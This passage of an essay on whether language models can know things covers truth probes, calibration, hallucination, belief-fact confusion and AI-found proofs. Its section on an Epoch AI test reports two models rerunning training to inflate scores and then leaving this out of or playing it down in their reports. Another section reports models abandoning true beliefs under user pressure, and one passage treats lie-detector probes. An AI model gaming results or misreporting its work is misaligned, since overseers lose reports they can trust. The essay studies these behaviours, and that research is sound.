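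Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three chatbots of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one 450 positions of a planet, with a number attached to ten of them, and asked for the missing numbers. The numbers were forces, but the instructions called them only "outcomes". Within one solar system the masses stay the same, so a single known value is enough. In the published example, the force is $2.91 \times 10^{-5}$ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), and the last position is (−20.28, −15.66). With the sun at the origin, Newton's law gives

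$$2.91 \times 10^{-5} \times \frac{26.06^2 + 7.01^2}{20.28^2 + 15.66^2} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Most of the chatbots' answers were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to recognise where it applied. Many pupils who can recite the law would also miss it in an unlabelled table of numbers, but a physicist probably wouldn't.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the orbit model and found that the original result depends partly on how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. The original model received positions as tokens rather than numbers, with 7,000 tokens for each coordinate. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as any other two. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these tokens with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Gravitational force depends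 on distance, so calculating it requires more accurate positions than these.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a little noise added in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. With the last 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. With only the last two, probes could read the force better than the shape, and the $R^2$ for the force rose to about 0.999. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse but enough to apply Newton's law, which requires only where the planet is and how it is moving. The model that used 100 positions was more accurate over long stretches, so training for accuracy did not push it towards computing the force.

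This is a good explanation of the original failure, but Liu and colleagues' probes show only that a model can carry information about the force, not that it uses this information to predict the next position. Their repair also required people who already knew the physics to choose how much the model could see. The repair doesn't show that a model which predicts well must have found the underlying law.

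But neither study supports the claim that a model trained on prediction knows nothing. The models in both studies learned only from coordinates, whereas a chatbot learns from thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model that did not learn gravity still learned the shapes of the orbits, which is roughly what Kepler knew about them.

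## Can a model tell true from false, and what it knows from what it does not?

A model might store many facts and still process true and false sentences in the same way. Bergstrom and West teach that language models lack a fundamental sense of truth and falsehood, and Notre Dame tells its instructors that generative AI can't distinguish fact from fiction. Lacking a sense of truth could mean not caring what is true or being unable to tell. Philosophers have argued mostly about whether models care what is true, while researchers have used probes to test whether models can tell true sentences from false ones.

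### The case for "bullshit"

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that what ChatGPT writes is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, but a bullshitter need not do either. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that a bullshitter must try to deceive us about "his enterprise". A student who bluffs through a seminar may say nothing false, but he pretends to be discussing a book when he is only trying to look prepared.

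Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit, because ChatGPT may have no intention to deceive anyone. Hard bullshit requires intending to mislead people about what one is up to, while soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth. They are sure ChatGPT produces the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its developers built it to sound like a person rather than to be accurate. They think it may produce hard bullshit too, because imitating human speech could count as posing as someone with something to say.

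The argument from ChatGPT's lack of intentions proves very little. A speaking clock also has no intentions, and so no concern for whether the time it gives is correct, yet people can set their watches by it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. Their thesis therefore leaves open how often ChatGPT is wrong and whether anything inside it separates truths from falsehoods. The argument from ChatGPT's design is better, but it leaves out the post-training that rewards correct answers.

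Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that Frankfurt was making a moral complaint about people who pursue some other motive at the expense of truth. Actors rehearsing a play don't care whether their lines are true, and nobody accuses them of bullshitting. Routledge also thinks that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps us find geographic north by following the Earth's magnetic field. After "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most likely next word is also the one that makes the sentence true. A reader objected in the comments that compasses become erratic near the pole. This improves the analogy, because likely words also differ from true ones in particular cases, such as when many people repeat the same myth.

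Hicks hoped the term would discourage students from using the technology, according to Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics*. In the journal article *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that this rhetoric is counterproductive in education because it undermines efforts to reduce harm. He cites a survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment in 2025, up from 53% the year before. The label evidently didn't deter many students, though the survey doesn't show how many would have used the tools without it.

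Fisher, another critic of the Glasgow paper, doubts that something without a mind can be indifferent to anything, or even say anything. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" as answering a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true or false. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT described a garden party in 1992 with photographers present. A month later, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspects that ChatGPT had started to check its answers, and thinks a model that does so is no longer bullshitting.

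This definition is useful because researchers can test it. Fisher assumes that a model without added checks only estimates which words are likely. But if the model's internal activity separates true statements from false ones, and this separation affects what it writes, then the model is already making something like an assessment.

### Looking for truth inside a model

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave language models simple statements about cities, animals, chemical elements and other topics, and trained probes to predict from the models' internal activity whether each statement was true. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. On average, the probes were right between 71% and 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 50% for guessing.

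Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that these statements included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negations, as they recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). A probe would fail like this if it had learned which words belong together, because "Paris", "capital" and "France" appear in both sentences.

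Collin Burns and colleagues had published a different method in 2022, which doesn't require anyone to label statements as true or false. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If a probe assigns probabilities to the two, they should satisfy

$$p(x) + p(\text{not } x) = 1.$$

A probe could satisfy this by answering 0.5 to everything, so the method also penalises indecision. For each pair, it tries to minimise

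$$\big(p(x) + p(\text{not } x) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x),\, p(\text{not } x)\big)^2.$$

If the probe gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation, the penalty is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. If it gives 0.5 to both, the penalty is $0 + 0.5^2 = 0.25$. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 67% for asking the models directly.

Remarkably, this works without labels, but neither formula refers to truth. "Most Westerners believe this" also tends to hold for a statement and fail for its negation, so a probe that had found popular opinion would score just as well. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added either "banana" or "shed" to the end of each text, and the method sorted the texts by the added word instead of by their content. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method was also unreliable when negations changed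 how a statement was phrased.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went back to labelled statements in 2023 but used a simpler probe. They averaged the activity for true statements and for false ones, and took the difference between the two averages:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}.$$

The vector $w$ points from falsehood to truth, and a probe can score a new statement by how far the model's activity on it lies in that direction. Researchers asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and shifted its activity along $w$ as it processed them. The shift could make the model treat a true statement as false, or a false one as true, so the model was using whatever lay along $w$. But the direction seemed to differ between closely related kinds of statement, such as those saying that a city is in a country and those saying that it is not.

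### Four conditions for a belief

After the failures with negation, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The more fully a representation satisfies them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

**Accuracy** requires that a probe reading the representation gives the right answer on facts the model should have learned. Researchers can check this only on claims whose truth is settled, not on claims like "humans have free will". But in any set of settled claims, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and the probe may be detecting one of those instead.

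von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for this fault. They had three models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and again in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They kept only questions that the ordinary assistant consistently got right. Most of the probes separated the two sets of answers well, but a probe could do this just by noticing which role the model had. So the researchers also placed the true answers after the role instruction, where the false ones already were.

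In another test, a model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The choices were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The scores below, for Llama 3.3 70B, give the chance that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a lower score means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

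| What the probe learned from | Different roles | Same role | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities and translations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict supplied information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

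All four earlier probes scored "[11]" as truer than "(13)" nearly every time, so they were mostly detecting whether the model was following instructions. The new probe was trained on the same kinds of statements about cities and translations, plus chemical symbols, but also on questions where the instruction was to give the wrong answer, so it learned to separate truth from instruction-following. Its perfect score in the last column is expected, since von Klinski and colleagues trained it to pass that test. Its 0.98 under the same role is more impressive, because its training contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. That score shows that a model playing a flat-earther still carries the information that the Earth is round.

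The authors expect there are more confusions they haven't found. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed their tests for confusion almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same role instruction. The probe comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which tested lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights. When the prompts gave the models a reason to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. They did much worse on 13 models whose training had given them a hidden belief that contradicted what they said, unless the detector could read the model's written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

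**Coherence** requires that beliefs fit together. If a probe finds that a model believes both "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also find that the model believes the two joined by "and", in either order. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. They used probes to estimate the probabilities the models gave to single statements and to conditional ones of the form "Given $x$, $P$". At most 0.21% of these sets of probabilities were exactly coherent. But the typical correction needed to make them coherent was only 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities, and about 5 or 6 for the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. As with the answers about platypuses, imperfect coherence is a poor reason to deny that models have beliefs.

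Dies and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a belief survives alongside the model's other beliefs. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They define the stability of a belief $P$ as

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x},$$

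where $x$ ranges over the other statements that the model doesn't reject and $t$ is the lowest probability at which it believes anything in that subject. Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities and 0.71 for medicines. The researchers then had a user disagree with the model three times. When they compared beliefs of equal confidence, the model's support for the less stable ones moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. In only 11 of these was the difference clear of statistical noise, so this is suggestive evidence that the probes measure something that matters for behaviour.

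**Uniformity** requires that one method of reading a model's beliefs work for every subject. If truth lay in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, a researcher couldn't use either to find out what the model believes about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this a practical requirement, and admit that a model could track truth piecemeal without meeting it.

The evidence is mixed. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that cleanly separated true answers from false ones before a conversation began. Researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few examples of opposite answers, false answers lay towards the "factual" end and true ones towards the other. A child playing this game still knows that snow is white, and perhaps the model does too. The direction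 may have marked which answer was expected in the conversation, as with the square brackets. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe worked with role-play, which makes this explanation more likely, but they tested it only on short exchanges.

**Use** requires that the model's output depend on the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends the newspaper, it was using that belief. Marks and Tegmark's intervention meets this condition for direct questions about truth. Also in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted a model's activity in directions that probes had associated with true answers. This raised the share of truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions from 32.5% to 65.1%.

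The best recent probes are much more accurate than those of 2023, but the clearest evidence that models use the information probes detect comes from older models and simpler probes. No one has shown that a model has a single general marker for truth that guides everything it writes. But a model's internal activity does differ between true and false statements for a wide range of plain facts, and in some experiments changing that activity changes the model's answer, so the claim that a model can't distinguish fact from fiction at all is false.

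### Does a model know when it doesn't know?

A pupil asking for the birthday of a minor poet needs the chatbot to recognise that it doesn't have the answer. Researchers usually test this ability through calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, and about 60% of the time when it states 60%. To measure how far a model falls short, they group its answers by confidence and calculate

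$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is $\tfrac12 \times 0.1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 0.05$. Good calibration isn't enough by itself. If half the statements in a test are true, a model that answers "50%" every time has an error of zero and has told us nothing.

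In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also judge reasonably well how likely their own proposed answers were to be true. The researchers then trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would get a question right. The predicted probability rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant document, but it was less well calibrated on new kinds of question.

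Post-training can damage a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model was almost perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training, with a calibration error of 0.007. Afterwards, in the version people talked to, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large.

More recent work has asked whether a model's stated confidence is connected to what it does. Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' stated probabilities predict their decisions, which makes it hard to dismiss these numbers as meaningless. This is evidence that the models are consistent, but not that they are calibrated, since a model can act on a stated confidence of 90% and still be right much less often than that.

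Other researchers have looked for the signal inside the model. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models the names of real and invented athletes, films, cities and songs. Some internal features were active for names that the model could recall facts about, and others for names that it couldn't. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chatbot decline to answer questions about famous people, while strengthening the "known" ones made it invent facts about people who didn't exist. The researchers had found these features in the model before it was trained as a chatbot, so post-training had apparently taught it to act on a signal that was already there.

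The Anthropic study that traced the Dallas sentence found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When researchers turned on the features for a known answer, it claimed that Batkin plays chess.

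This mechanism also explains some mistakes that occur without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI scientist, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that other people had written. It seems to have recognised his name, which suppressed the refusal, even though it couldn't recall one of his papers. People make a similar mistake when they feel sure they know an actor's name and then produce the wrong one. The signal is real, but it partly reflects familiarity with a name, which doesn't guarantee that the model can recall the particular fact.

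### Why models make things up

If models carry signals about what is true and what they know, it is puzzling that they hallucinate, that is, present false or invented statements as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, offers an explanation. The researchers asked a chatbot three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

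Pretraining is part of the explanation. A model can learn spelling because the same patterns recur throughout its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to learn each one separately. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then roughly as many again probably don't appear at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model should then get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. It could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but pretraining rewards it for continuing text plausibly, and the text rarely continues with "I don't know".

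Post-training could correct this, but the tests that developers compete on mostly reward guessing. They usually give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p$ if it answers and zero if it abstains, so guessing raises its expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions and each reliably answers 600 correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the rest and scores 600. The other guesses on the remaining 400, gets 40 right and scores 640, but makes 360 false statements.

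Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering is then worth it only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > t.$$

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model is 60% sure, answering earns an average of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so it should abstain. If it is 90% sure, the average is $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ points, so it should answer. School exams that deduct marks for wrong answers work the same way.

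The scheme helps only if models can act on a stated threshold. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, with thresholds from 5% to a third, GPT-5.6 Terra changed its decision close to the right point. The smaller Qwen3 32B was further off, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B was further off still. The result suggests that strong models could respond sensibly to penalties, although these thresholds were all low and a test that discourages guessing would need high ones.

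This explanation has already reached teachers. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, compare chatbots to students who haven't done the reading and raise their hands anyway. In their pilot study, students evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources, and one praised it because it "touches on everything you could think of to ask". Wineburg and Ziv are right to worry that a confident tone hides how little support an answer has. But they also describe chatbots as "programmed to provide authoritative responses", whereas on Kalai and colleagues' account, nobody programs the confidence in. Models learn to guess because of how people score them, and developers can change the scoring.

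OpenAI illustrated the choice with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of them, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A ranking that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

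## What do a model's errors and achievements show about its knowledge?

Most people judge a chatbot by what it writes and will never see the results of a probe. A teacher who wants to convince a class that language models know nothing can show them a ridiculous mistake, and an enthusiast can reply with a hard problem that a model has solved. Neither example shows what a model knows unless we can rule out other explanations for it.

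In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it when tired, distracted or short of memory. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical English, but hardly anyone can follow it on first hearing. With a pencil and a minute, most people can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died. They already knew the rules when they first heard the sentence, but they ran out of working memory.

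This distinction could excuse any mistake, so it needs a test. A pupil who can't name the capital of Australia may have forgotten it for a moment or may never have learned it. Her teacher can give her more time or word the question differently, without hinting at the answer. If she then writes "Canberra", she knew it, and if nothing helps, she probably didn't.

Right answers need checking too. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, because he was responding to slight movements people made when he reached the right number. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines often neglect the difference between competence and performance, so a mistake that would be considered a slip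 in a person is taken as evidence that a machine lacks the ability.

### Facts that work in only one direction

The reversal curse is a mistake that looks like real ignorance. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described it in 2023, after training GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest version of the model was right 50% of the time on facts that began with the name and 96.7% on facts that began with the description. When the question reversed the order, it was right 0% and 0.1% of the time. It didn't give the correct name a higher probability than a random one, so there was no sign that a better question would have brought out the fact.

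They found a milder version with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet. But someone who had learned that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* would probably at least find his name familiar when asked who wrote it.

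The models could make the inference itself, since they could answer in either direction when the prompt contained the sentence about Hawthorne. They had trouble only with facts stored in their weights, probably because of how pretraining works. A sentence that begins with a name trains the model to produce the description after the name, but not to produce the name after the description. This explanation also fits the editing experiments by Meng and colleagues, who treated a fact as a lookup that starts from its subject.

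Researchers have since found ways to reduce the problem. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues built a model that fills in gaps anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next token, and it beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a poem. The reversal curse therefore seems to come from one-directional training rather than from language models in general. The Tom Cruise question is no longer a good classroom test, because the 2023 paper made it famous and a chatbot can look up the answer.

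The reversal curse shows that a model can know a fact more narrowly than a person does. On Budding's account of tacit knowledge, one mechanism should produce all the answers about a fact, and Berglund's models didn't meet that requirement for reversed questions. But GPT-4 could still have known who Cruise's mother was when it failed to name Pfeiffer's son.

### Confusing a belief with a fact

In the 2025 study *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave 24 models 13,000 questions, some of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when X was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better when the false belief belonged to someone else, such as "James".

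It would be hard to explain why these models did well with James if they had no concept of belief. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked for another explanation of the errors. They gave 10 open-weight models 1,000 statements, half of them false, and replaced "believe" with other expressions. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "believe", it was 28 points higher for true statements, and with "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher for false ones.

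The models often checked whether the statement was true instead of answering the question they were asked. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43% of responses mainly did this. When the statement was false, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. When Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction not to check facts, average accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for four expressions, including "I believe" and "I think". An instruction to check facts lowered it to 37.2%.

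The instruction not to check facts doesn't reveal what the user believes, so most of the original errors came from misreading the task. But about a fifth of the answers were still wrong, and nobody has shown that the same explanation holds for the largest commercial models. The errors are also odd evidence of ignorance, because a model can do worse on false statements than on true ones only if it registers, at least roughly, which ones are false. A chatbot that replies "No, you don't believe that" to someone who thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is wrong about what the person believes, probably because it has the right information about the wall.

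### Giving in under pressure

A person who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain doesn't usually give up the belief because a friend asks them to. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models do by trying to argue 16 of them out of five propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is Spain's capital and that 2 + 2 = 4. Eight of the models were available in October 2025 and the other eight in February 2026.

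Every model eventually gave in. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. When a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to take a risk "just between us", it replied that there was nothing left to hide behind and that the Earth was flat. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted this kind of pressure but gave in to philosophical arguments, sometimes only after the researchers had started criticising how the models argued.

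One of those arguments was the no-knowledge claim itself. The researchers told each model that it didn't know the proposition was true and was only repeating a pattern from its training data. A model that agreed then had to explain how it could reject the claim that the Earth is flat. A reader of Descartes may admit that they can't prove they aren't dreaming, but they don't conclude that Madrid might not be in Spain. No model kept the proposition while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, as most people do with Zeno's proof that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise.

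This is a real weakness. If a model knew that Madrid was the capital in Williamson's sense, that knowledge should have helped it resist a user who offered no evidence. But Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way on a proposition if it agreed with the user or suspended judgment in any of five conversations. They don't report how often either happened, and they didn't test people.

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s show how much that matters. He asked participants to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given an obviously wrong answer. Roughly three quarters agreed with the group at least once, but only about a third of the participants' answers were wrong. By the any-conversation standard, most of them failed to stick to what they could see. But they could still compare lines, and the models hadn't lost their knowledge of geography either, since they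 rejected the false claim at the start of each new conversation.

It would be more informative to know which beliefs are fragile. Dies and colleagues measured a belief's stability by counting how many of the model's other beliefs leave it intact. They found that confidence explained less than half of the variation in stability. Different models also tended to have trouble with the same statements, even after the researchers allowed for confidence, and larger models weren't consistently more stable. A model can therefore give a confident answer based on a fragile belief, and whether it does depends partly on the fact, not just on the model. Stability isn't always good, though, because a model whose beliefs never changed would also keep its mistaken ones.

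### The mathematics of 2026

Errors like these would be easier to take as signs of general ignorance if models hadn't also begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is a standard function that estimates this number, the hypothesis is equivalent to

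$$\lvert \pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x) \rvert < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \quad \text{for every } x \ge 2657.$$

There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The difference of 130 is well within the permitted 550. Checking more values of $x$ could never prove the hypothesis, because it covers infinitely many.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found while working with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement and a full proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Claude can't have recalled an existing proof, because the hypothesis had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000 and somebody would have claimed the money if a proof had already been in print.

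Alpöge is an expert, however, so the result is evidence about a mathematician and a model together. OpenAI's October release shows more clearly what a model can do alone. The company had given a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). It reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%, and it provided complete Lean proofs for 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. When it had published ten such results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many problems the model had failed to solve. For the October release, the figures show that the model failed on about nine in ten problems.

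Even so, models have improved very quickly. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked the best models because they couldn't multiply numbers consistently. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the best school pupils in the world. In the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems.

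Recall explains some apparent discoveries. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and a website tracks which are still open. It changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people had solved some of them years earlier. According to Scientific American, models are good at finding such forgotten proofs, including ones in preprints that experts don't know about. This kind of search is useful, but it can't explain proofs of problems that specialists were actively working on and knew to be open.

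Lucky guessing can't explain them either. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took between one million and 20 million tokens. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each step, and each move takes ten tokens to write. There are then $10^{50}$ possible sequences, and 20 million tokens are enough to write out only 40,000 of them. To find a proof, the model has to use what it has stored about earlier mathematics to choose promising moves. Also, only 78 of the 372 results were single counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find.

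The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised his own favourite technique in two of the October solutions, to problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He still called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He also pointed out that mathematicians are often said to have only a few tricks, which they apply over and over. Even if the model only recombined existing ideas, seeing that an old technique will work on an unrelated problem is a large part of doing mathematics, and a system that stored only which words tend to follow which would have no way to do it.

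### Why a proof doesn't settle the question

A proof helps a model meet the justification condition for knowledge. Krzanowski and Lipińska objected that a model's written reasoning explains where an answer came from, not why it is correct. But a valid proof explains why the theorem is correct, so on this point a model that produces one has better grounds than most people have for anything they believe.

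It does much less to show that the model believes the theorem. Lean checked all 17 million lines, and nobody thinks that Lean knows anything about prime numbers. Claude helped to find the proof, but a sceptic can say that this only makes it a more powerful tool than Lean. Goddu and colleagues hold that only an agent with aims of its own can know something, and no theorem, however difficult, could refute that. Anyone who already accepts that models have beliefs, and who thinks that knowledge is true belief from a reliable ability, should find the proofs very persuasive.

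Some mathematicians think the proofs leave out what matters most. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them for all sorts of new results. These are good reasons for people to study the proofs, but they concern what mathematics is for. If no human understands a proof yet, that doesn't tell us whether the model that found it does.

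A better reason for caution is that people had chosen and stated the problems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes what he considers his second-best result, a theorem that is "shockingly easy to prove". The achievement was finding the right general definitions, and the proof then took only a few pages. Solving 372 problems that other people had formulated is weaker evidence of the ability to find such definitions.

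### An invention that models failed to make

In October the research group Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a new method of post-training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours on the specialised chips that train AI systems, but no internet access. They were meant to match the improvement from a recent method developed by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

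Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that didn't count. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Two newer models whose training data probably included the paper also fell short of its result, so part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea, not just having one.

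The models' reports were worse than their methods. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation in the scores. If scores vary by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the true level, even though the method is no better. Sol's report left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Yet both models had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the extra runs would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 had described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

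It is therefore hard to put the false impression down to ignorance. The relevant information was in the models' own reasoning but missing from, or played down in, what they reported. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. It looks a lot like the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described, which is compatible with knowing the facts. The failure to invent a good method is weaker evidence, since this was one task and most human researchers with the same budget might have failed too. But it isn't an isolated result. Epoch AI also gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

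### Do models lack originality and critical thinking?

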